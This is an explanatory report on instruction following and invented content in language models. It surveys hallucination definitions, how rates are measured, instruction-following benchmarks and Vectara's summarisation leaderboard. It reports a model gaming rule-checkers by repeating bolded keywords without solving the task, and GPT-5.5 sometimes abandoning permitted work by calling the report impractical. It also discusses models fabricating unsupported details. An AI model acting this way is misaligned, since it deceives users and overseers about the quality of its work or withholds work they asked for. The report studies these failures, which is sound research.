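# Instruction following and invented content in frontier language models: how hallucination rates differ across tasks with a strict specification

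## What it means to follow a specification and what counts as invented content

People who use large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude to draft documents, fill in forms or write software usually attach requirements, such as a length or a source the text has to draw on. The *specification* is everything that the user or the system requires of an output. A model may meet the specification, openly break it, decline the task, or deliver most of it and flag what is missing. It may also fill a gap with a detail that neither the supplied material nor real-world facts support. This case is awkward because the output then tends to look finished. Such a detail is *invented content*, or a fabrication. Much of the literature classes it as *hallucination*, an umbrella term for unsupported or false output that researchers define in several conflicting ways.

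### How a model produces text

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into numbers. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, gives the example of "Mary had a little", where the likely pick is "lamb". Always picking the most likely token can make prose formulaic, so developers adjust a setting called temperature, which controls how often less likely tokens are picked.

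A document pasted into the request is part of the text so far. It shifts the probabilities, often strongly, but unless developers add a separate check, no step in this loop compares the finished sentence with the document. The model's computation can still reach past the next token. *Next token prediction is a misleading term*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's research on rhyming verse, in which researchers found traces of the coming rhyme inside the model before the line reached it, and changed what the model wrote by altering those traces.

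The probabilities come from training, which runs in stages. In *pretraining*, developers have the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters (its internal numbers) so that the right token becomes more probable. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), they maximise the sum of log P(x_t | x_<t) over the positions t of each text, where x_t is the token at position t and x_<t is everything before it. The result is a *base model*, which has a good deal of knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. Given the text "Now I will write a Python function to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit", a base model may well continue with working code, but CSET notes that it likely gives nothing useful when the same task is phrased as a polite request.

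*Instruction tuning* (or supervised fine-tuning) deals with that. Developers collect pairs of instructions and good responses and train the model on them with nearly the same objective, except that it now predicts the tokens of the response, given the instruction. *Reinforcement learning* comes next. The model writes its own responses, these are scored, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can be based on human preferences, usually through a second model trained to predict which response people would prefer. It can also come from an automatic check, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the method for tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and code.

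Many current models also have a *reasoning mode*, in which they write out intermediate reasoning before the answer. The same report gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube". A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle in its written reasoning before settling on the coffee bean. One base model can be developed into both forms. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes how the openly documented Olmo 3 family branches from a shared base into an instruction-following version and a reasoning version. For most leading commercial models, outsiders know much less about what happened at each stage.

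### Three properties and five responses

Three properties of an output are easy to confuse. *Instruction following* is how well the output meets the stated requirements, whether or not its content is true. *Faithfulness* is how well it agrees with the source material supplied for the task, and *factuality* is how well it agrees with real-world facts.

Suppose a shop asks a model for a 100-word description of a portable speaker, aimed at hikers and based on the manufacturer's specification sheet. The sheet lists a weight of 640 grams, a splash-resistant case and three colours, but no battery life. Here are five things the model might return.

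| Response | Right length? | Agrees with the sheet? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words, listed features only | Yes | Yes | Meets the request |
| 160 words, listed features only | No | Yes | Constraint violation |
| 100 words, with "20 hours of battery life" | Yes | No, the sheet has no such figure | Invented content |
| 100 words, plus a note that the battery life is missing | Yes, if the note does not count | Yes | Abstention |
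| 100 words, with the weight as 460 grams | Yes | No, the sheet has 640 | Distortion |

A word counter is enough to catch the 160-word text. The twenty-hour text passes the word count and probably reads better than the accurate version, since hikers want to know about the battery. Catching that error, or the one in the 460-gram speaker text, requires checking the sheet. The 460-gram figure is a *distortion* because the model altered a true fact to make the product seem to suit the audience in the request.

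Factuality also differs from faithfulness. If the speaker does run for twenty hours, the invented figure is factual but unfaithful, because nothing the shop supplied supports it. If the manufacturer misprinted the weight, the first response copies the error, so it is faithful but not factual.

The output format needs a place for a model to indicate that information is missing. A person reading the reply will see the note about the battery, but a web form that accepts one block of exactly 100 words has no room for it. Designers can provide an *escape value*, a permitted entry such as null or "insufficient evidence", so the model can do this without breaking the format.

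"Write it from this sheet" is an instruction, so the twenty-hour text does break the specification, though not visibly. Instruction following and faithfulness overlap wherever a requirement concerns the sources, and some of the disagreement over definitions comes from that overlap.

### Two taxonomies of hallucination

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term back to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then used it for any passage that the input did not support, even a true one. As models began answering questions without a source, it came to cover false statements in general. Liu and colleagues use Sherlock Holmes to show how these definitions conflict. A model is given a passage that says Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but when asked where he lives, it replies that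 he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher may call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on open question answering would call it correct.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls two ways of classifying hallucinations widely accepted. The older one separates *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the source, from *extrinsic* ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. The 460 grams is therefore intrinsic and the twenty hours extrinsic. The newer one, from *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), separates *factuality* hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts or can't be verified against them, from *faithfulness* hallucinations, which depart from the supplied context, contradict other parts of the output or depart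 from the user's instruction.

Two 2025 papers revise or criticize these divisions. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) keeps the terms intrinsic and extrinsic but judges extrinsic hallucinations against the model's training data. So a model whose training data stops in September 2023, asked later for the most recent Summer Olympics, can answer "Tokyo" and be wrong without hallucinating. The paper's intrinsic category also includes content that the input neither supports nor contradicts, so the invented battery life fits the wording of both categories. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) criticizes the split between factuality and faithfulness for confusing where an error comes from with the test that evaluators apply to it.

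### Whether a broken instruction is a hallucination

Several surveys count a failure to follow instructions as a hallucination. In Huang and colleagues' example, a model is asked to translate the question "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish and replies that the capital of France is Paris. The reply is true, but they class it as a faithfulness hallucination of the subtype "instruction inconsistency", which *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) also lists. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, makes "instruction hallucination" a separate category and includes ignored length limits among the examples. *HAD* (2025) includes wrong format, length and tone, while conceding that these are failures to follow instructions and don't involve contradictions in content. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, give the broadest definition, in which a faithfulness hallucination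 is any response that fails to follow some instruction. By that definition, a model hallucinates if it is asked when Joe Biden took office and whom he defeated, and gives only the correct date.

There is a decent case for counting an answer as a hallucination when it departs from what the user asked for, even if its facts are correct. A checker that looks only at facts won't detect the problem. *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) gives the example of a request for three Spanish explorers who sailed around the globe. A model that lists Ferdinand Magellan, who was born in Portugal and sailed under the Spanish flag, can get every fact about him right and still have dropped part of the question. The paper calls this "intent hallucination".

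But the same label also covers the other example, in which the user asks for a summary of an article but forgets to attach it, and the model writes a summary anyway. That summary has no source, while the Magellan answer contains no made-up fact. These seem like quite different failures, and a single rate that combines them cannot show which one a model is prone to.

Liu and colleagues instead say that an output hallucinates when it implies at least one claim that is false in a stated *reference world*, such as a document, a database or the current state of a web page. In their example, a software agent (a model that acts through tools) is told to click "Submit" on a page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". An agent that reports clicking "Submit" has hallucinated a button, while one that has an accurate picture of the page but ignores its goal has made an instruction-following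 error, which they list separately. Anthropic also scores the two separately in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with one measure for "ignoring explicit constraints" and another for "input hallucination", meaning misrepresentation of files, tool outputs or earlier messages.

Separating ignored instructions from invented content matters most when asking whether better compliance brings more invention. Suppose a model used to exceed a 100-word limit and now always meets it, but has started making up battery lives. If both errors count as hallucination, its hallucination rate might not change. From here on, an ignored instruction is therefore a *constraint violation*, and the word "hallucination" appears only with a given benchmark's definition of it.

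The term "invented content" is also useful because it describes only the output, not what happened inside the model. Liu and colleagues use "incentive errors" for cases where a model may register its own uncertainty but training or prompting has pushed it towards a confident answer. The twenty-hour figure could be an incentive error or another kind of error, and the shop cannot tell which because it has only the text.

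### What a hallucination rate measures

A hallucination rate is the number of outputs, or parts of outputs, that evaluators judge to be hallucinated, divided by the number of cases they considered. The rates in the later sections differ in how they define both numbers and in how they treat refusals.

The same set of responses can give different hallucination rates depending on the denominator. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly, and declines the remaining 30, its hallucination rate is 30% of all questions. It is 43% of the questions the model attempted (30 of 70), which is how Bang and colleagues calculate the rate in their short-answer test. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a healthcare benchmark, counts refusals as incorrect and measures the share of incorrect responses that were confident answers, which gives 50% (30 of 60).

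Whether hallucination rates are calculated over attempted questions or all questions can reverse a ranking of real models. Bang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and found that, among the questions each model attempted, Llama-3.1-8B was wrong slightly more often than GPT-4o, 48% against 45%. But Llama had declined 83% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%, so as a share of all questions, wrong answers come to about 8% for Llama and 43% for GPT-4o. Llama also got only 9% of all questions right, against 53% for GPT-4o, so a low share of wrong answers may be a poor measure of how useful a model is. *KGHaluBench* (2026) provides a clearer comparison, between two small models whose answers matched the reference descriptions equally often, 38.8% of the time. One hallucinated on 30% of questions and the other on 58.7%, because the first abstained more often.

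Researchers also disagree about what to count in the numerator. In their short-answer test, Bang and colleagues count an unverifiable answer as a hallucination because every question has a known answer. Liu and colleagues would mark a claim that nobody can evaluate as "unknown" and not automatically count it against the model. Under their approach, evaluators who treat the speaker's sheet as the only reference, but do not also declare it complete, would mark the invented twenty hours as unknown.

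Hallucination rates also depend on whether they are calculated per response or per claim. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, found that the two rates can rank models differently. A per-response rate counts a whole response as hallucinated if it contains one ungrounded fragment, so long answers with optional extras do worse. Scoring by the share of supported claims has the opposite weakness, since a model can keep its score high by writing very little. Bang and colleagues therefore also measure how many supported claims a long answer contains, against a target of 32.

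Studies use different rules to decide what counts as a refusal. MedMemoryBench searches for stock phrases of abstention, while Bang and colleagues use a *judge model*, a language model that scores the outputs of others. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), which studies code that names nonexistent software packages, treats a reply with no usable code as a refusal. Such a reply names no packages, so it lowers the hallucination rate per reply but doesn't affect the rate per package mention. Refusals in that study ranged from 1.27% for one model to 31.51% for another, so they can lower the per-reply rate substantially.

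## How instruction following is measured

A short program can check some requirements, such as a word count, a required phrase or a specified opening word. Researchers call these *verifiable instructions*. To build a benchmark, they attach one or more of these instructions to each of several hundred requests, collect a model's responses and run the matching program on each. The program always gives the same response the same score, whereas people and judge models are less consistent.

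### IFEval

In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, an influential set of 541 prompts built from 25 types of rule. They report instruction-level accuracy, the share of rules that a model follows, and prompt-level accuracy, the share of responses that follow every rule in the prompt. GPT-4 scored 83.6% on instruction-level accuracy and 76.9% on prompt-level accuracy. Prompt-level accuracy is usually closer to what a user cares about, and the gap between the two widens as prompts contain more rules.

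Even when a rule is simple, a program that checks it can wrongly fail a response. A model told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" may put that sentence in bold, and a program that looks for the exact characters will then fail the response because of the formatting marks. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a "loose" score to the strict one. The program tries every combination of removing bold and italic marks, the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:") and the last line, and passes the response if any version complies. The loose score can also wrongly pass a response, since one that is too long may meet its word limit once the program deletes a line. The choice of score made little difference for GPT-4, whose prompt-level score was 76.9% on the strict measure and 79.3% on the loose one.

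### IFBench

By 2025 many models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. Part of that may have been practice, because developers had started making training data from IFEval's own list of rules. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) tested this with IFBench, a set of 300 prompts that each combine a request from a real chatbot conversation with one or two rules from 58 new types. For example, a response might have to contain two statements for every question, or have every Nth word in French. Human annotators checked that each rule made sense for its request.

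Scores were much lower on IFBench, which uses new rules, than on IFEval. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's rules. That seems right, but they also chose some of the new rules because they were hard, so the size of the drop reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty.

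The best IFBench score has since passed 80%. In May 2026 Ai2 (2026), the research institute that created IFBench, published results from the benchmarking organisation Artificial Analysis. xAI's Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 77.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 75.9%. The leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although Claude Opus 4.7 matched Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on Artificial Analysis's broader index of ability. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggests that developers focus their training on coding and tool use, which rarely improves precise instruction following.

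### Why compliance falls as rules accumulate

IFBench attaches at most two rules to a prompt, but a company's standing instructions to a model can include dozens. If a model keeps each of N rules with probability p, independently of the others, it keeps all of them with probability p^N. With 80 rules, small differences in p matter a great deal. The model would keep all 80 about 45% of the time if it were 99% reliable on each rule, about 20% of the time at 98%, and under 2% of the time at 95%.

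*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) provides a test of this simple model. In July 2026, Eliav had five models write short essays under lists of 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were the same every time: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, an exact first word, an exact closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or forbade particular words. Each model wrote 160 essays at each list length. The predictions below take p from each model's result at ten rules and assume that p stays constant.

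| Model | Perfect at 10 rules | Predicted at 40 | Observed at 40 | Predicted at 80 | Observed at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 77% | 23.8% | 60% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 71% | 31.2% | 51% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0% | 52% | 11.9% | 27% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 28% | 10.0% | 8% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 12% | 9.4% | 1% | 0.6% |

About four of the 800 essays with 80 rules were perfect, and none with 120 or 160 were. Eliav loosely describes this as a collapse to zero by 80 rules for every model. The simple model fits Qwen 27B, the weakest of the five at ten rules, quite well. For the stronger models, it greatly overestimates how many essays will be perfect as rules are added. Claude Sonnet 5's implied p falls from 99.4% at ten rules to 96.5% at 40.

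The mix of rules can't easily explain this. The five fixed rules are the harder ones, and they make up half the list at ten rules but only a sixteenth at 80, so the average rule gets easier as the list grows. Eliav also found the same floor at 80 rules when counting only those five. If p were constant, 70 extra rules about vocabulary wouldn't change performance on the original five. One plausible reason they do is that every required word has to fit into the same short essay, which makes the word count and the paragraphs harder to control.

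Eliav also varied how the rules were presented, but no layout fixed the models' failures to follow them. A bulleted list had no consistent advantage over plain lines. Moving the rules from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to the user's message changed the share of rules followed by up to 8.7 percentage points when there were 160 rules, but it helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the fifth. When Gemini Flash was given 40 or more rules as prose or a table, it often returned only a fragment of what looked like its own rule-checking instead of an essay, which broke many rules at once.

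The simple model assumes that p is constant and that the rules are independent, and either assumption could be wrong. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested them separately, using 15 models, 36 types of rule and lists of one to 12 rules. The independence assumption was fairly accurate. The average correlation between failures on two rules was 0.07, where 1 would mean that they always fail together. The main exceptions were rules that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails every rule that refers to the sentence count.

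The probability p of keeping any one rule was not constant. Across all models, it was close to 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1) for a list of k rules, so each added rule cut it by about 8%. That gives 72% for a single rule and about 41% for each rule in a list of eight. Models kept all eight rules in 5.7% of cases, whereas multiplying the eight 41% probabilities together would give less than 0.1%. The gap is probably an effect of averaging over very different models. GPT-5.5 kept every rule in lists of six at least half the time, while 12 of the 15 models fell below half by three rules.

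Vasileva found that as the list of rules grew, compliance fell twice as fast for rules about structure as for rules about vocabulary. On average, models hit an exact sentence count 100% of the time when it was the only rule, but 54% of the time across the whole test. For avoiding a forbidden word, the rate fell only from 98% to 90%. Leaving a word out takes a single decision, whereas hitting a sentence count requires a running count until the last sentence. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested each type of rule alone and still found wide variation in p, with GPT-4o at 98% for including keywords and 62% for hitting a specific character count. A more realistic formula therefore multiplies a different p for each rule and lets every p fall as the list grows.

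The choice of rules may also explain why benchmarks rank models differently. Claude Opus 4.7 followed every rule in 49.6% of Vasileva's prompts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 39.4%, but Gemini scored higher on IFBench. Formatting may have contributed to this reversal, because Gemini left out the required answer tags more than half the time.

Asking a model to plan before writing didn't improve its success rate. Giving it five attempts and counting the best one raised success by at most 22 to 24 percentage points. Independent attempts would have raised it by 51 to 54 points, so models evidently tend to fail the same prompts again.

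### From 500 rules to 5,000

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested models on up to 500 instructions by using only one kind, which was to include an exact word in a business report. The score was the share of the words included, not the share of reports that included every word. This score would stay level if the probability of following each instruction did not depend on the length of the list. It fell for all 20 models as the list grew, and the best model included 68% of the words when given 500.

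The decline differed by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, both reasoning models, stayed near perfect through 150 words or more and then dropped. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, while smaller models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku fell early and levelled off at around 7% to 15%. Models were most likely to favour the start of the list over the end when it had about 150 to 200 words. As the lists grew, models increasingly left words out instead of using a near match, such as "accountable" for "accountability".

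These limits are already out of date. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, reran the test in 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize extended the vocabulary to 10,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words through 5,000, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro left out nearly half by 2,000. Some failures no longer looked like accidental omissions. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and output an explanation that the report was impractical, and Gemini 3.1 Pro could use up its output allowance on reasoning and return little or no report.

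GPT-5.5 can include thousands of listed words, but in Vasileva's test it followed every rule less than half the time once there were seven. There is therefore no general answer to how many instructions a model can follow. Keyword inclusion is about the easiest rule to scale, and a model that includes 99% of 5,000 words still omits about 50. A report with 50 omissions would fail under Eliav's scoring but be nearly perfect under Arize's.

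### When the wording changes

A model may also follow a rule when it is phrased one way and break it when it is phrased another. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) began with word limits and the small open model Qwen3-8B. It found that changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many test cases fail. The researchers then gave each of IFEval's 541 prompts a set of ten close variants. Some variants reword the request, some add an extra rule that doesn't affect the original ones, and others alter a detail such as the word count. A model passes the set only if it passes all ten.

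GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original IFEval. It scored about 78% on the stricter reliability measure, a relative drop of 18.3%, but this was still the highest score among the 46 models tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo's relative drop was 54.7%. The ranking also changed, with Gemma 3 27B placing 17th on IFEval and seventh for reliability.

GPT-5 is more consistent than its drop might imply. It scores 78%, whereas ten independent tries at 95.9% each would all succeed only 66% of the time. This suggests that its failures cluster on particular requests, so rephrasing such a request may not help much. Dong and colleagues had more success with generating several responses and rejecting the bad ones, which lifted the small Qwen3-4B above Llama 3.3 70B, the strongest open model in their comparison.

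### Omitted and misread parts of a request

Most requests contain requirements that can't be checked by counting words, such as which people a list should include. Hao and colleagues built FaithQA, a benchmark of 20,068 queries, for these cases. They use "intent hallucination" to mean either omitting part of a query or misreading it. To test for omission, they ask for factual lists, stories and poems that must meet several conditions. To test for misreading, they ask about several documents but leave one out, so the correct response is to point out that it is missing.

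A judge model, GPT-4o, breaks the query into separate requirements, sorts them into mandatory, important and optional ones, and marks which ones the response meets. The score is the weight of the requirements met divided by the total weight, multiplied by ten. In the earlier request for three Spanish explorers who sailed around the globe, "explorers", "from Spain" and "sailed around the globe" are mandatory and "three" is important. If mandatory requirements weigh 3 and important ones 2, the total weight is 11. A list that meets all of these requirements except "from Spain" earns 8 of the 11, or 7.3 out of ten.

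Hao and colleagues compared these scores with human ones on 1,000 responses from the omission tasks. The mean squared error was 0.50, against 4.72 when the judge gave an overall score without the breakdown. They don't report the same comparison for the missing-document tasks, so there is less evidence that the judge's scores are accurate there.

Among the 2024 models tested, GPT-4o gave a perfect response to 49% of the factual queries, but to only 6% of the requests to summarise and compare articles when one was missing. Its average score on that task was still 7.6 out of ten. Averages like this can hide invented content, because a summary that covers a missing article can still meet most of the other requirements.

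Hao and colleagues also conclude that perfect responses become rarer as conditions are added, but their figures are mixed. When the number of conditions rose above four, GPT-4o's share of perfect responses fell from 70% to 43% on history questions but rose from 42% to 53% on technology questions.

Their examples of misreading include responses in which the model made up the missing article and treated it as real, and others in which it said the article was hypothetical before going on. In both cases the model should have pointed out that the article was missing, but only the first is invented content, because the second doesn't present the article as real.

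### Perfect scores for invented answers

One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, and for the name, location and year in fewer than 487 words. The sample response in the paper names John Gamgee, London and 1876. The scoring program checks only the word limit, so a response naming Edwin Marsh, Bristol and 1902, all made up for this example, would get the same perfect score, as would "I don't know". With a 400-word minimum instead, a short, honest answer would fail and a long invented history of the rink would pass.

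The five models almost never followed 80 rules at once, yet in a second experiment by Eliav they invented no answers to questions about facts missing from a supplied text.

Training against such a checker can make the mismatch worse. Pyatkin and colleagues used rule-checking programs as the reward in reinforcement learning, and a version of Tülu 3 rose from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. But they also show a trained model's response to a maths problem about a flower shop's profits. The prompt required at least 972 words, several keywords and some highlighted text, and the model repeated the keywords in bold, over and over, without solving the problem. This isn't invented content, because nobody would mistake it for an answer, but the model had learned to pass the program's checks without helping the user.

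They then tried adding a second reward from a model trained on human preferences. A response that followed the rules got a bonus if the preference model rated it highly and a penalty otherwise. General response quality, which had dropped from 33.5 to 21.3 on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, recovered to 31.6. But most of the gain on IFBench disappeared, leaving the score at 30%.

Newer benchmarks check more than form. *LIFT* (2026) describes two that use expert-written criteria: AdvancedIF, with an average of 6 to 10 per prompt, and ComplexConstraints, with 10 to 40. *LIFT*'s own benchmark includes rules about what the content must cover and rules that apply to only part of a response. A content rule could require the speaker description to mention battery life. A response with an invented figure of twenty hours would meet that rule unless the scorer also compared the figure with the manufacturer's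 sheet.

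## Additions and changes when a model rewrites a document

A person can compare a handful of speaker descriptions with the manufacturer's sheet, but a benchmark with thousands of texts needs a program to do the comparing, and the program makes mistakes of its own. Summarisation is the simplest task in which to study this. The article holds everything the summary needs and the instruction is to add nothing, so the model has no gap to fill. (Questions that a document cannot answer come in the next section.)

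### How Vectara's leaderboard works

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from business documents, has run a widely cited ranking of models by hallucination rate since 2023. In November 2025 it replaced the original 1,000 mostly short articles with about 7,700 new ones of up to 32,000 tokens, covering ten fields that include law, medicine and sport. About half of the new articles are simple, such as a news feature about panic attacks, and the rest are complex, such as a reference manual's account of which pins set a chip's boot mode. Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also stops outsiders from checking the scores.

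Every model receives each article with the same prompt, which includes the rule "Summarize using only the information in the given passage. Do not infer." The prompt also tells the model not to use internal knowledge and limits the summary to 20% of the article's length. If the text is unreadable or insufficient, the prompt tells the model to return a fixed sentence saying it cannot summarise the text.

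Vectara's detector, HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), then compares the summary with the article and scores the summary between 0 and 1. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* describes the detector as a pure classification model, so it is not a judge model and is faster and cheaper to run than a large language model.

The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that HHEM flags, excluding articles that the model declined to summarise. Vectara publishes the answer rate separately and limited its launch chart of the top 25 models to those that summarised at least 95% of the articles. A model could still skip about 385 articles. If it would have got all of those wrong, skipping them would lower its rate by about five percentage points, a large difference when the leading rates are below 5%.

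At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its most capable model, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1, all of which can reason before answering, were above 10%. Rates were higher for complex articles than for simple ones and generally rose with article length.

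These rates are much higher than those on the old articles, where Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* listed OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.8% in August 2025. Vectara chose harder articles after the leading models' scores had become close together near the top, so the higher rates don't mean that models got worse.

Vectara sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and its launch post ends by recommending both, so it has a commercial interest in high hallucination rates. The rates may still be accurate, and Vectara's researchers have published some of the most unflattering evidence about HHEM.

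### How detector errors change the rate

Two numbers describe how often a detector is wrong. Its *sensitivity* is the share of unfaithful summaries that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of faithful summaries that it passes. If p is the true rate of unfaithful summaries, then:

measured rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries are unfaithful, and a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 93%. It catches 40 of the 50 but flags about 67 of the 950 faithful ones. The measured rate is about 10.7%, more than double the true rate of 5%, and most of the flagged summaries are faithful. With the same detector, a perfect model would have a measured rate of 7%, and a model with a true rate of 10% would have a measured rate of 14.3%, which is only about a third higher than the first model's even though its true rate is twice as high.

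The same arithmetic limits how often HHEM can wrongly flag faithful summaries. If a detector flags unfaithful summaries at least as often as faithful ones, the rate it measures can't be lower than the share of faithful summaries it wrongly flags. HHEM measured a rate of 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so it wrongly flagged at most 3.3% of that model's faithful summaries. If the same limit holds for Gemini 3 Pro, more than 10% of its summaries were unfaithful by HHEM's standard, and false alarms explain little of the gap between the two models.

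HHEM could wrongly flag a larger share of one model's faithful summaries than another's, perhaps because one model copies phrases from the article and the other rewords them. Suppose 5% of each model's summaries are unfaithful and HHEM catches 80% of those. If it also flags 2% of one model's faithful summaries and 10% of the other's, the measured rates will be 5.9% and 13.5%. The ranking therefore depends more on whether HHEM is equally accurate for every model than on its average accuracy.

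### How accurate the detectors are

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested hallucination detectors on difficult cases. They started with summaries by ten models from Vectara's old leaderboard and kept the articles on which five popular detectors, including an open version of HHEM, disagreed most. Some articles were written to trick models, for example by combining facts about two unrelated people in the same profession. Eleven annotators, most of them experts in detecting hallucinations, labelled 660 summaries.

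The detectors did little better than chance. Bao and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which random guessing scores 50%. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge model, did best with 57.7%. HHEM-2.1 scored 55.7% and its open version 51.4%. Detectors would do much better on ordinary summaries, because the selection removed the errors that they catch easily. Most of the passages were only a few hundred words long, so the benchmark is a poor guide to how well detectors work on texts of 32,000 tokens.

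The annotators often disagreed too. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance, they reached 0.75 for summaries that were clearly faithful or clearly not, and 0.58 when they also had to identify questionable cases. Both figures were measured after the annotators had discussed their differences. In the first round, agreement was sometimes as low as 0. A detector can't match a human standard more closely than the humans match one another, so some of what counts as detector error is uncertainty about the right label.

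*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) added three datasets that were not selected for disagreement between detectors. The open version of HHEM had a balanced accuracy of 64% to 77% on these datasets when it scored whole summaries. No detector averaged 78% or more across all four datasets. Vectara's current leaderboard uses a commercial version of HHEM, which may be more accurate.

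Tamber and colleagues also developed FaithJudge, a more accurate way to judge summaries. It gives a model the article, the summary to be scored and other summaries of the same article in which people have marked and explained the mistakes, so that the model can look for similar errors. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 FaithBench summaries that had clear, unwanted errors and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 faithful ones. Its balanced accuracy was 84%, compared with at most 69% for o3-mini without the annotated summaries.

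FaithJudge's ranking of the ten models was also closer to the human annotators' ranking. It reversed six of the 45 pairs of models, whereas Vectara's leaderboard reversed 16. (Bao and colleagues had compared an earlier version of the two rankings and judged that they generally aligned well.) However, FaithJudge requires people to annotate several summaries of every article, which would be a huge job for a set of 7,700.

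Newer judge models do better without such examples, but their accuracy still varies by task. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges on 12 sets of claims and documents. GPT-4o averaged 76.1 out of 100 and o3 averaged 82.1, but o3's scores ranged from 67.8 on one set of news summaries to 92.2 on another task. A single accuracy figure for a detector may therefore not apply to the texts someone wants to check.

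### Additions that are true

A summary can add details that are missing from the source but not invented. Vectara's *Why does DeepSeek R1 hallucinate so much* gives the example of an article that consists only of the title "Weekly Idol" and a sentence naming the show's two hosts. DeepSeek R1 summarised it as a "South Korean television show" with those hosts. "South Korean" is true but isn't in the article, so the summary is factual but unfaithful.

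In FaithBench, Bao and colleagues call an addition "benign" if general knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports it and a reader would accept or welcome it. "Unwanted" errors contradict the passage or add something that is neither in it nor true. "Questionable" errors are cases on which people may reasonably disagree. The table gives the share of each model's summaries with at least one error, first counting only unwanted errors and then all three kinds. Ranks among the ten models are in brackets.

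| Model | Unwanted errors only | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% (1) | 65.6% (2) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3% (2) | 62.3% (1) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.5% (3) | 67.2% (4) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% (4) | 83.6% (7) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.5% (5) | 65.6% (2) |

The rates are so high because the articles are the difficult ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls the most places, from fourth to seventh, when all three kinds count. In 21% of its summaries, the worst fault was a benign addition. A reader who wants useful background might not mind such additions, but a lawyer who needs to know exactly what a contract contains probably would.

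Vectara's current prompt forbids the use of internal knowledge, so adding "South Korean" would break an explicit instruction and can fairly be counted as a failure. But the leaderboard's rate therefore combines true additions with false ones, so it is not a rate of invented content, and the published figures don't separate the two. FaithJudge doesn't separate them reliably either. It flagged 34 of the 84 summaries whose worst fault was a benign addition and passed the other 50.

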